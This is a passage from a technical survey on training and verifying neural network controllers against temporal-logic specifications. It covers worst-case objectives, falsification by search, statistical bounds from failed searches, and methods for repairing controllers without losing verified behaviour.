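- the original distribution over starts
- starts that a classifier still marks as impossible, in case the controller can learn to handle them
- starts that the classifier marks as possible but on which the current controller does badly

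For a deterministic plant, one safe run shows that a start is possible, while a failed run may reflect a poor controller. This is why So and colleagues give the known successes extra weight when they train the classifier. They also keep a list of the worst possible starts from earlier rounds and train on all of them, which stops the controller from swinging between the latest failures. When they removed this list, training became unstable.

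### Worst case over what?

The minimum score over starting states accounts only for variation in the starting state, so a controller with a worst-case score of 0.2 in an undisturbed simulation may still fail in a light wind. The abstract of Dutta and colleagues' paper mentions sampling disturbances as well as starting states, but the paper's plant equation has no disturbance input, so the proofs cover only the undisturbed model.

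Constant model errors, such as a wrong value for a car's mass or the grip of the road, can be handled in the same way as starting states. For example, So and colleagues add these quantities to the state as variables that never change, so a starting state consists of a position, a speed and a level of grip. Their controller receives these values as inputs. If the real car cannot measure grip, training must withhold it from the controller too, or the score will apply to a controller with an input that the real one lacks.

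Disturbances can change at every step, so two disturbance inputs over 40 steps add 80 variables to the search for the worst case. If the plant is deterministic and the network is fixed, an opponent that watches the trajectory can do no more harm than one that chooses the whole sequence in advance, because every state is predictable. If the dynamics are random, the harm can depend on what the opponent knows when it chooses. Grand-Clément distinguishes opponents that choose before seeing the current state, after seeing it, or after seeing both the state and the command, and the last kind can do the most harm.

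Sensor errors change the network's input but not the plant's true state. If a car is at 17 m but its sensor reads 19 m, the network gives the command for 19 m, and the effect of the error depends on how sharply the network's output changes between the two positions.

Some methods take the worst case over one quantity and the average over another. Robust training of image classifiers usually averages over the images and takes the worst small perturbation of each. The equivalent for a controller would be to find the worst score from each start in any permitted wind, then average those scores over the starts. If A scored 0.9 from four starts and −0.1 from the fifth in the worst wind, and B still scored 0.2 from every start, A would rank higher under this objective.

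### Between the average and the minimum

The soft minimum covers the whole range between the two objectives. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies the equivalent formula for a loss, a number that training tries to lower:

(1/t) · ln( average of e^(t · loss) )

As t approaches 0, this becomes the average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss. If the loss is the negated score and t = α, this quantity equals the negative of the log-sum-exp soft minimum, up to a constant. In the first example, the preference switches from A to B at α ≈ 5.3.

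*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) analyses the gap between this tilted loss on a sample and the ordinary average loss on the whole population. Even if that gap is small, the loss from the worst starting state outside the sample could still be large.

Cipriani, Scagliotti and Wöhrer (2023) tested the range on a classifier in *A minimax optimal control approach for robust neural ODEs*. A neural ODE is a network whose layers act like time steps of a differential equation, so training it resembles finding a control input. They prove that any local optimum of their worst-case problem also satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for a weighted sum of the losses, in which only the worst cases have positive weight. The weights aren't known in advance, so the method estimates them during training by making each case's weight proportional to e^(c · loss).

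Cipriani and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two classes of points in a square. They placed four perturbed copies 0.02 away from each of 200 training points, then compared weighting the copies equally, weighting them exponentially with c = 100, and training on only the worst copy of each point. Margin accuracy is the accuracy in the strip between the classes, which contained no original training points. The last column gives the share of mistakes made with over 70% confidence.

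| Training | Test accuracy | Margin accuracy | High-confidence mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbed copies | 94.12% | 56.52% | 78.50% |
| Equal weights | 94.26% | 56.80% | 72.57% |
| Exponential weights | 94.12% | 57.14% | 65.13% |
| Worst copy only | 94.68% | 58.31% | 55.76% |

Training on the worst copy gave the best final results, but its loss oscillated strongly. Exponential weights made training steadier but the result somewhat less robust. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate than equal weights, which is true in the margin but not for test accuracy. The accuracy differences are small and the experiment has no feedback controller, so it is better evidence about the stability of training than about which method is best for control.

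Other objectives lie between the extremes, such as the average of the worst few scores, or the total shortfall, which adds up how far each failing score lies below zero. The table shows which controller is better under each objective in the two examples.

| Objective | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A | C |
| Average of the two worst scores | A | C |
| Soft minimum, α = 10 | B | C |
| Minimum | B | Tie |
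| Minimum, with ties broken by the sum | B | C |
| Total shortfall | B | C |

The total shortfall gives the right choice in both examples because a high score from one start cannot offset a failure from another. It still allows trade-offs between failures, since four failures of 0.02 give a smaller total than a single failure of 0.1. Training also stops as soon as every score reaches zero, so a user who wants a margin should measure the shortfall from a small positive score instead.

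### Choosing an objective and a check

No published experiment appears to compare Dutta and colleagues' method with Yaghoubi and Fainekos's on the same benchmark. The closest comparison of the objectives is by So and colleagues, who trained controllers with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but varied how it chose starting states and model parameters. Their baselines included domain randomisation, which chooses these at random and so optimises average performance, and RARL, in which an opponent learns to make the task harder.

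Feasibility-Guided Exploration had the highest overall safety rate on starts that at least one method could keep safe. On difficult starts in tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, it covered over 50% more than the best existing method. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling into a small gap between two platforms. Feasibility-Guided Exploration eventually took a third of its samples from starts near the gap and solved them, while another method with a different rule for choosing starts did not. These tasks only required the system to avoid unsafe states, so the results may not apply to controllers that must also reach a goal.

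The sum is a reasonable choice when the starts call for similar behaviour, or when X₀ may contain impossible starts. It also suits applications where rare failures are acceptable and the training distribution matches how often each start occurs in use. The minimum is better when every start must succeed, the user has good reason to believe that every start can succeed, and improving the result from one start tends to worsen it from another. A user can also begin with the sum and move to a soft minimum, as Yaghoubi and Fainekos do.

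Whether to check a controller by proof or by search depends more on the plant and the specification than on the training objective. A proof is worth attempting when the system has few state variables, X₀ is small or easy to divide, and the plant model is a ReLU network that fits the real system well. Region stability requires a proof. When the plant is available only as a simulator, or the formula spans hundreds of steps, a search is usually the practical option.

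## Searching for failures after training, and retraining on them

A controller can satisfy its specification from every starting state in the training sample and still fail from a state between two of them. This happened twice with Yaghoubi and Fainekos's car when its range of headings was wide.

A successful test from one starting state covers more of X₀ when the score changes slowly with the starting state. If moving the start by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d, a start with score s guarantees success only within a distance s/L. In Yaghoubi and Fainekos's quadrotor experiment, described below, the starting positions fill a rectangle of 0.03 by 0.05, and the first training sample contains its corners and centre. Some positions lie 0.017 away from the nearest sample. Even if all five samples reached the highest possible score, 0.025 for that task, they would guarantee success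 across the whole rectangle only if L were below about 1.5. With scores of 0.01, the limit falls to 0.6. Users rarely know L, and it can easily exceed these values when the closed loop drives neighbouring trajectories apart.

Sometimes a failure between samples is unavoidable. Suppose a post stands in the road, and the controller steers a car left around it from one sampled starting state and right from another. The plant and the network are continuous functions, so the car's sideways position when it reaches the post changes continuously with the starting state. The car therefore hits the post from some starting state between the two samples.

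Continuity also makes failures easier to find, because they occur in small regions rather than at isolated points. For example, if a start scores −0.02 and L is 2, every start in X₀ within 0.01 of it also fails.

### The loop

The usual remedy alternates between training and falsification:

1. Train the network on the current data.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search X₀ for starts that violate the specification.
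3. Add what the search finds to the data.
4. Retrain and search again.
5. Stop when a search uses up its budget without finding a violation, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Methods differ in which failures they keep for retraining. Yaghoubi and Fainekos permanently keep every failing start in the sample. Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, draw new random starts in every round and add only the latest failures. This covers more of X₀, but older failures drop out of the data. They note that their loop is not guaranteed to converge. Retraining also changes the network's commands everywhere, so it can introduce new failures, a problem that *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses.

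### A teacher for the failed trajectories

Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained small networks to steer a car or a quadrotor along a path connecting a series of waypoints. From every start in X₀, the vehicle must stay inside a tube of fixed radius around the path until it reaches the target set at the far end.

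The teacher is an MPC scheme. At each state it finds the nearest waypoint, aims for one a few places further along, and minimises the distance to that waypoint plus a penalty on control effort. Aiming ahead makes the steering more stable, because the vehicle often can't reach the nearest waypoint from its current state. The MPC objective includes neither the tube nor the target set. Clavière and colleagues tuned it by trial and error until the teacher met the specification in practice, so the teacher isn't guaranteed to meet it.

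The first network learns from 200 states for the car or 100 for the quadrotor, each paired with the teacher's command. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's command and the teacher's. The search then looks for starting states from which the vehicle leaves the tube or never reaches the target. Clavière and colleagues add a rule that the velocity must never point away from the next waypoint, so that they can measure both failures with one distance. A vehicle that stops short of the target doesn't break this rule, so a user should check arrival separately.

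### Carrying a change back to the starting state

Random search uses only whether each trajectory passes or fails. Clavière and colleagues also use the state x(j) where a passing trajectory came closest to failing, which they call the critical point. They take the direction e from x(j) towards the nearest limit, and then need to find a shift of the starting state that moves x(j) along e.

Let K(t) be the matrix of derivatives of x(t) with respect to x(0). At the start it is the identity matrix, and the chain rule gives

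K(t+1) = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂N/∂x) · K(t)

The bracket is the same one that carries the effect of the weights through time in training. A small shift d of the start moves the critical point by K(j)·d. Solving K(j)·d = e would give the exact shift, but this equation may have no solution. Clavière and colleagues instead consider how far the critical point moves in the direction e, which is eᵀ·K(j)·d. Among all shifts of the same length, this is largest when d points along

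K(j)ᵀ · e

The search moves the starting state a distance δ in this direction. If that takes a variable outside its range in X₀, the search sets the variable to the limit it crossed.

For example, let y be a vehicle's sideways distance from its path and v its sideways speed, with y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t). We use the simple rule u = −0.25y − 0.5v in place of the network. From y = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the distances are 0.4, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.05, and then they shrink. If the tube ends at 1.3, the trajectory stays inside, and the critical point is at step 2. The distance there equals 0.75y(0) + 1.5v(0), so K(2)ᵀ·e = (0.75, 1.5), and the initial speed has twice the effect of the initial distance. A step of length 0.1 in this direction changes the start to y = 0.445 and v = 0.689, and the vehicle then leaves the tube at step 2, where it reaches 1.37.

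Yaghoubi and Fainekos's training method already contains most of this calculation. Continuing their backward recursion for λ to step 0 gives the derivative of the score with respect to the starting state, so anyone who has programmed the weight update can add a gradient search with little extra code.

A gradient search can get stuck where no small shift makes the trajectory worse. Clavière and colleagues therefore restart their search from a new random point after a limited number of steps, or whenever it finds a violation.

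### Relabelling, and what the search found

A violating trajectory passes through states where the network should have acted differently. Clavière and colleagues query the teacher for its command at these states and keep the answers that differ clearly from the network's. Each round adds 100 state-command pairs for the car or 50 for the quadrotor. They keep all the earlier data in the training set, because a network trained only on the latest failures would probably overfit to them and lose behaviour that was already correct. Querying only at failures takes fewer calls to a slow MPC scheme than DAgger, the imitation method that Yaghoubi used for the boat, which queries the expert at every visited state.

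To compare ways of searching, Clavière and colleagues took networks from different stages of training and allowed about 250 simulations per search.

| | 13 car networks | 10 quadrotor networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with restarts: violations per network | 0 to 61 | 7 to 47 |
| Uniform random search: violations per network | 0 to 44 | 0 |
| Regular grid: violations per network | 0 to 5 | too many grid cells |
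| Networks on which gradient search found nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Networks on which random search found nothing | 8 | 10 |

Gradient search found more violations than random search on 11 of the 13 car networks. Gradient search took about 23% longer on the car and slightly less time on the quadrotor. A grid with four values per variable has 256 cells for the car's four state variables and almost 17 million for the quadrotor's twelve.

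Gradient search moves toward violations, so these counts don't measure how much of X₀ fails. For example, 47 violations in 250 simulations don't mean that 19% of the starts fail.

On one car network, gradient search found no violations, while random search found two and grid search found one. If the training loop had relied on that gradient search to decide when to stop, it would have accepted a controller that fails.

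Clavière and colleagues then ran the whole loop on 25 tasks for each vehicle, with randomly chosen network sizes and at most 25 rounds. It succeeded on 20 car tasks and 24 quadrotor tasks, and 40 of these 44 took five rounds or fewer. One quadrotor controller that took five rounds learned from only about 300 labelled states. Success meant that the last search found no violation, but the researchers did not prove that none existed.

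### Retraining on the robustness score

Yaghoubi and Fainekos's loop needs no teacher, because it uses the robustness score to determine which way to change the weights. Their search uses simulated annealing from the S-TaLiRo toolbox, which tries random changes to the starting state and accepts any that lower the score. Early on, it also accepts many changes that raise the score, which helps it escape local minima, but it accepts fewer of these as the search goes on. It needs only simulations, not derivatives.

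When the search finds a violating start, the algorithm adds it to the sample and repeats the weight update until no step improves the result. If the new start still fails, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise, it searches again. As printed, the algorithm checks only the new start, so here too a user should recompute the exact scores of the whole sample.

In the main test, a quadrotor with six state variables takes off from rest and must get behind a wall. The goal is a small box on the far side, directly opposite the starting area, so the quadrotor has to swing out around the end of the wall and come back. It must be in the goal at some point between steps 32 and 35, with 0.05 seconds per step, and it must never touch the wall:

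G[1,35](not in the wall) and F[32,35](in the goal)

The goal is 0.05 wide in its narrowest direction, so no trajectory can score more than 0.025. This makes the sharpness α of the soft minimum critical. With α = 100, a soft minimum over 35 steps can fall ln(35)/100 = 0.036 below the true minimum, which is more than the highest possible score. The soft maximum over the four goal steps can exceed the true maximum by 0.014, so a quadrotor that hovered 0.01 outside the goal for all four steps would get a positive goal score of about 0.004. Yaghoubi and Fainekos used α = 1000, which limits the two errors to 0.0036 and 0.0014.

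Training began with evolutionary search on the five samples. For this task, the search minimised the average distance from a rough path around the wall, with an extra term for reaching the goal in time. The search took about 30,000 seconds, or eight hours, and left one of the five trajectories in violation, which gradient training then repaired. Simulated annealing then found three adversarial samples in turn, and the algorithm retrained on each. The gradient training took only about 1,000 seconds in total.

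For comparison, Yaghoubi and Fainekos trained a second controller with evolutionary search alone. They maximised the lowest score in the sample and also retrained this controller on failures.

| | Evolutionary search, then gradients | Evolutionary search only |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 31,000 s | about 86,000 s |
| Adversarial samples found before the search came up empty | 3 | 6 |
| Violations on a fine grid afterwards | a few, small | a few, larger |

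Only the first method had the rough path to follow, so the gradients alone do not explain the difference in time. The last row matters more for judging a controller. Simulated annealing had found nothing more to repair in either controller, but testing a fine grid of starting positions revealed violations in both.

The trained network nearly always gave the highest or lowest permitted command, which is also what the theoretically optimal strategy does for this kind of problem. These extreme commands may make further retraining harder, because an S-shaped output function is almost flat near its limits and passes on very little gradient.

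### What an empty search proves

Uniform random search has one advantage over the cleverer methods, which is that its failure to find anything has a precise meaning. If a share p of X₀ fails, the probability that n independent, uniformly drawn starts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 250, this probability drops to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

If 250 random starts all succeed, the share of starts that fail is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. When n starts all succeed and n is large, this upper bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 simulations.

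A share of 1.2% can be a large region. A box that fills 1.2% of X₀, with the same proportions as X₀, covers 11% of each variable's range when there are two state variables, 33% when there are four, and 69% when there are twelve. All ten quadrotor networks of Clavière and colleagues passed 250 random tests, but gradient search found failures in every one.

The limit also assumes a single test of a finished controller. A controller that fails from 1.2% of its starts has a 5% chance of passing 250 random tests. If a training loop produces 20 such controllers and tests each one this way, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A user should therefore run a final test on new starts drawn after training, rather than rely on the search that ended the loop.

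The limit also holds only for starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained a network to accelerate, coast or brake on a highway. Their first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 tests in which the car ahead braked hard. Cars in the training simulator rarely braked hard, so the network had not learned to brake in time. A new network, trained with frequent emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 tests, which puts its failure rate below 0.3% for starts of that kind.

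A verification tool then found 11,059 regions of states in which the new network's command broke the conditions for safe driving. Simulations started from one state in each region ended in 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard. The 1,000 test starts had come from a narrower range of states than the tool examined.

A directed search doesn't draw its starts independently, so it gives no comparable percentage, but the random restarts within it allow a weak statement. If 250 simulations consist of 25 restarts with ten simulations each, and none finds a violation, then with 95% confidence the search would find one from fewer than 11.3% of starts. Those starts include the failing region, so the region is also limited to 11.3%. This limit is much looser than 1.2%, although the search is far more likely to find a failure.

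A stronger conclusion requires a coverage guarantee. If every point of X₀ lies within a distance r of some tested start, and every tested start scores more than L·r, then no start in X₀ fails. For the quadrotor's rectangle of starting positions, if L = 2 and the lowest score is above 0.005, a grid of 9 by 15 starts would be enough. It is difficult to find a reliable value for L and, with more state variables, to simulate enough grid points.

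### Newer ways to search

When simulations are expensive or the plant's equations are unknown, a search can learn a surrogate, a cheap model that stands in for the real system. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, proceed as follows:

1. Run one experiment on the real system with a random input.
2. Fit a neural network that predicts the rate of change of the state.
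3. Replace the network with a short formula that gives nearly the same predictions.
4. Use an optimiser to find the input with the lowest smoothed robustness score according to the formula.
5. Try this input on the real system. If it causes no violation, add the new trajectory to the data and return to step 2.

The formula in step 3 reduces accuracy somewhat, but it gives the optimiser exact derivatives and a much easier problem. Step 5 is essential because the surrogate may predict a violation that doesn't occur in reality.

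Kötz and colleagues tested the method on a magnet that floats above a coil while a neural network controls the current. The search chooses how the desired position changes over time, not the starting state. Two specifications, one with a tighter tolerance than the other, require the magnet to settle near the desired position soon after any deviation. A third describes the first three seconds of a single move in detail. Many of the violations came from changing the desired position so often that the magnet never had time to settle.

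Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used the same benchmark but let a language model choose the inputs. The model receives the formula, the signal names, the results of recent attempts and the time at which each attempt came closest to a violation. The table compares both methods with tools from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that allows up to 1,500 simulations per run. FReaK also learns a surrogate, but its surrogate is linear. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python counterpart of S-TaLiRo, optimises the score without modelling the dynamics. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the average number of simulations in those runs.

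| Search | Tighter tolerance | Wider tolerance | Single move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kötz and colleagues, at most 10 experiments | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.4) | 6 (4.8) |
| FReaK | 10 (2.0) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (192.3) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, at most 100 simulations | 1 (97.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| Uniform random search | 10 (38.6) | 0 | 0 |

Violations of all three specifications exist, but Ψ-TaLiRo found none for two of them in ten runs, partly because of the kind of input it tried. In another part of the competition, every tool had to use inputs that stay constant for a while and then jump. With these inputs, Ψ-TaLiRo found violations of the single-move specification in all ten runs, but still found none for the wider tolerance. A search may therefore find no violations because of the family of inputs the user allowed.

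The language model matched or beat every competition tool on 14 of the 21 specifications, which covered five systems. It did best where the signal names suggest what to do. When asked to push a car above a speed limit, it chose full throttle and no brake on its first attempt, while random search never found a violation. Besides struggling with the magnet, it found no violation for a steam condenser with a recurrent neural network controller, whereas FReaK found one in every run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small model by current standards, and found that more capable models generally did better.

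Random search found no violations of six of the 21 specifications, even with as many as 15,000 simulations for each. FReaK found violations of all six in every run.

Other methods change what the search optimises or how it builds a failure. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses either a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate. The network version can use existing tools for attacking neural networks, and the tree provides readable conditions that lead to violations. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Kavraki and Vardi, 2024) uses a planner to look for a path to failure through a larger system that contains the controlled one. This method outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car that uses a neural controller to avoid obstacles. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) offers three search methods: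 gradient steps, a swarm of moving candidates, and a second network that learns to turn random numbers into likely counterexamples.

Coverage-guided search tries to avoid repeating similar tests by preferring those that produce new patterns of activity inside the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this approach. One tool it covers, FalsifAI, applies the approach to neural network controllers, using an outer loop to explore new behaviour and an inner loop to search locally for a violation. The approach relies on the assumption that more varied activity exposes more errors, but the survey lists the strength of this link as an open problem. High coverage of the network's activity also doesn't mean that the tests cover X₀, so it provides no guarantee of the kind described above.

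*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) covers the state space more directly. It uses randomised trees to divide the space into boxes and approximates the whole failing region up to a chosen level of coverage, rather than collecting a few isolated counterexamples. Computing the region exactly would take too long even for small networks. The method trains functions that certify safety, but the same idea could be used to add entire failing regions to a controller's training data.

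### Why retraining can fail

Training may not be able to remove a failure that a search has found. According to Yaghoubi and Fainekos, success may be impossible from the starting state, the controller may lack memory, the network may be unsuitable, or its weights may be poor.

The results of Clavière and colleagues suggest that small network size is a common cause of failure. Of the nine car tasks with only three or four neurons in the first hidden layer, five were unsuccessful, while all 16 with a wider first layer succeeded. The car has four state variables, and a layer with three neurons reduces them to three numbers, so the network always gives the same output for some different states. The one unsuccessful quadrotor task had a large network, but the sharpest curve in its path was about twice as sharp as in any other quadrotor task.

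Leung and Pavone trained a robot to wait in one region and then drive to a goal without touching an obstacle, varying the positions of the first region and the obstacle. Training on the robustness score alone produced poor weights, and the robot learned to pass the obstacle only on the right and missed the first region whenever it lay to the left. Adding a term that rewards similarity to 32 human demonstrations taught it to use both sides. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports a related problem.

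This 2025 paper found that without a good initial controller, retraining can't easily remove the counterexamples, which accumulate until training fails. A first stage that makes nearly all trajectories converge avoids this.

Some failures, like the one with the post in the road, have a cause that more training can't remove. As long as the network steers left from some starts and right from others, retraining only moves the failing start somewhere else between the two groups. The controller must either pass on the same side from every start or switch explicitly between two networks, which makes the command discontinuous.

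When a teacher supplies the labels, they may be wrong. If the MPC scheme also fails from an initial state from which the network violates the specification, training on its commands teaches the network to fail in another way. Running the MPC scheme from that state before using its commands as labels would reveal this.

If some failures remain after retraining, the controller's weights can also be adjusted during operation. Leung and Pavone's network, which has a memory of the past trajectory, succeeded in 91 of 100 noisy simulations after five rounds of search and retraining. They then had the network predict its score at every time step, and adjusted the weights of its last layers by gradient steps whenever the predicted average was negative. All 100 simulations then succeeded, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. Each prediction took about a tenth of a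 second, which may be too slow for some systems.

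## Repairing failures without losing what worked

Retraining a controller on a starting state where it fails can also change its commands in other states, because they all depend on the same weights. Suppose a controller sets a car's acceleration to u = a + b·p, where p is the position in metres and a and b are the weights. The derivatives of u with respect to the weights are 1 and p. A gradient step that corrects the command at 20 m by 1 m/s² also changes the command at 10 m by (1 + 10·20)/(1 + 20·20), or about 0.5 m/s², even if that command was already right. In a deep network, it is harder to predict how much a correction in one state will change the commands in others. When retraining causes a network to lose earlier abilities, machine learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

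Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, measured forgetting on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. They divided the starting states into 900 small rectangles and used a verification tool to identify rectangles in which every start provably succeeds. Retraining the network on failing starts with one reinforcement learning method repaired 23.9% of the rectangles that contained failures. However, the tool could no longer prove success for 89.1% of the rectangles it had previously verified. Some of these may still succeed, because the tool's bounds are loose, but the user no longer has a guarantee for them.

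### Old data and small changes

The simplest remedy is to mix old, correct behaviour into the retraining data. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* tested this on a controller that must keep a car from hitting the one ahead. Half of each training batch came from the failures and half from 100,000 safe transitions of the original controller. Repeated retraining produced a provably safe controller, but 97% of its commands differed from the original ones, by an average of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a similar test on a ReLU network, 48% of the commands changed, by an average of only 0.036. Both percentages count differences as small as a millionth, so the average is the better measure of how much behaviour changed. Old data reduce forgetting at the states they contain, but commands at the states in between can still change.

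Another option is to change few weights, or change them only slightly. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) adjusts a single layer by solving an optimisation problem with integer variables. The solution satisfies the output constraints at a given list of inputs while keeping the network's performance as high as possible. In some experiments that adjusted the last layer, the problem had no solution. The last layer can't give different commands for two states if the earlier layers produce the same output for both.

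Small weight changes don't guarantee small behaviour changes either, as *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) points out. If 50 neurons each output 1, adding 0.02 to each of their weights in the last layer changes the command by 1. Constraining the behaviour directly is safer. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry do this for one special network architecture. Their method repairs the controller at a known counterexample without violating safety on a separate set of states.

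### Protecting the starts that already succeed

Lu and colleagues' own method, incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR), protects the rectangles for which it has a proof. It tries to repair those in which at least one of 100 sampled starts fails. The remaining rectangles have neither a proof nor a known failure, and ISAR ignores them. It takes the failing rectangles one at a time, beginning with those closest to success, and repeats these steps:

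1. Add random noise to all the weights.
2. Compute the average robustness of the failing samples, plus a multiple of the average logarithm of the robustness of the protected samples.
3. Accept the new weights if this total rises and, as usual in simulated annealing, sometimes even if it falls.
4. Reject them in any case if a protected sample now has a negative score.

Because of the logarithm, the search penalizes a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 as much as a drop from 0.8 to 0.4, so a drop of a given size matters most for starts that barely succeed. Implementations need to correct a sign in step 3, because the printed probability of accepting worse weights is always greater than 1.

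ISAR repaired 23.5% of the failing rectangles in mountain car and 81.4% in a second task, in which an underwater vehicle had to keep its distance from a pipe within limits for 30 seconds. A rectangle counts as repaired if all 100 samples succeed, and only some of the repaired rectangles also passed verification. ISAR lost no proofs in either task. Without the protection of old successes, the search took 15 seconds instead of 360 for mountain car but lost the proofs for 29 rectangles. For the vehicle, it took 27 seconds instead of 1,560 but lost the proofs for 9 rectangles.

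The search protects only samples, so the guarantee comes from verifying every rectangle again at the end. This verification took an average of six minutes per rectangle for the vehicle and 33 for mountain car, which is too slow to repeat after each change of weights. If a protected rectangle failed the final check, the user would have to repeat the repair with more samples or a stronger penalty, though Lu and colleagues did not encounter this.

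The low figure for mountain car is due partly to caution and partly to the difficulty of the task, since an MPC scheme with a standard solver found successful trajectories from only 2 of 8,173 failing starts. Imitation learning on those two trajectories eliminated about 90% of the controller's proofs.

### Patching only the regions that fail

ISAR can change the command at every state, as long as the protected starts still succeed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* instead uses the failed proof to choose which commands to change and leaves the rest unchanged. The method, ReachECO, needs a controller that divides the state space into box-shaped cells and gives a single command in each. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which are equivalent to a digital circuit of small lookup tables but can be trained by gradient descent.

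ReachECO works forwards in time to find failures and backwards to repair them:

1. Compute boxes that contain every state the closed loop can reach at the next step, and cut them along the cell boundaries.
2. Flag a box if its command might lead to an unsafe state before the next step, or into the losing set, which contains states from which failure is known to be unavoidable.
3. Look for another command that keeps the whole box safe. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence of two commands, then three, and so on.
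4. Choose one command for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, staying close to the original commands.
5. Resume the calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The car-following task shows why step 3 has to go back to an earlier time step. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can slow the car by up to 100 m/s² relative to the car ahead, far more than real brakes can. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car needs a gap of more than 20²/(2·100) = 2 m to avoid a crash. If it is 3.5 m away and doesn't brake, the gap after one step is 1.5 m. The cars have not touched, but no command can prevent a crash. The repair has to change the command at 3.5 m, where full braking still works.

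Step 4 can fail because two boxes in the same cell may need different commands. ReachECO then looks for a correction further back in time. The finished patch is a small extra circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. The correction is zero in all other cells.

The paper proves three properties of ReachECO. If ReachECO returns a controller, no trajectory of the model from the initial set enters an unsafe state within the certified period. That period is unlimited if the computed set at some step contains the set at the next step. ReachECO always stops, although it may report that it found no repair. It finds a safe controller if the computed bounds can prove some choice of commands safe, the search considers those commands, and the solver in step 4 has enough time.

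| | Car following | Spacecraft docking | Car with two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Controllers tested | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe simulations before repair | 12–33% | 0%, 0% and 24% | 0% |
| Cells changed | not reported as a count | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time for repair and proof | 2 s or 19 s on average | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 42 s |
| Certified period | unlimited | until docking | up to 100 steps |

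For car following, the shorter time applies when ReachECO is given the exact losing set in advance. In that case, it changed 8.2% of the commands, by an average of 0.036. The retrained ReLU network had the same average change, so the gain over retraining depends on the measure and the network. When ReachECO was given only the requirement that the cars must not touch, it changed 12.6% of the commands, by an average of 0.057.

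Here the repair improved both safety and ordinary performance. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because each crash carried a penalty of 2,000. In the docking task, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. No tool in the 2025 verification competition could certify the task's full initial region, which was smaller than the one ReachECO used.

The car with obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells, several in places that simulated trajectories almost never visited. These changes may have removed rare failures, or they may have been needed only because the computed boxes were too large.

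All three systems are small, and the search takes a lot of computation when a repair has to start many steps before the failure. The patch leaves commands unchanged only outside the repaired cells, so a trajectory that used to succeed may pass through one of these cells and end up somewhere else. It will still be safe if the controller has a certificate, but it may take longer or use more energy.

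ISAR, by contrast, works with ordinary networks and general STL formulas, but it is not guaranteed to find a repair even when one exists. An earlier method, AutoRepair (2023), finds failing trajectories and fine-tunes the network on corrected behaviour. Like other methods that work on individual trajectories, it needs a separate proof afterwards to cover all starting states.

### Switching between controllers

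One could also train a separate controller for each region of starting states. If the system chooses a controller at the start and keeps it for the whole run, repairing one controller cannot affect starting states that use another, so the old proofs for those states remain valid. Lu and colleagues mention this option but prefer a single network because it uses less memory and computation. Choosing the right controller also requires measuring the starting state accurately enough to identify its region.

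Switching during a run is riskier, because a trajectory can cross from one controller's region into another's, and the proof for each controller alone no longer applies. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) consider a learned controller with a backup that takes over when it predicts danger. Frequent switching can cause unwanted behaviour and reduce performance, so they use data from the backup to retrain the learned controller, changing it as little as possible. Lu and colleagues tested an MPC backup of this kind. In the underwater task, it rescued 26.6% of the failing starts but caused failures from 4.9% of the starts that had succeeded. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2025) extends repair to systems with unknown dynamics.

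### Learning from attacks on walking robots

A controller retrained only on failures may learn to treat every situation as dangerous. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, when they fine-tuned a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The original controller had already been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in caves and tunnels, and it rarely fell.

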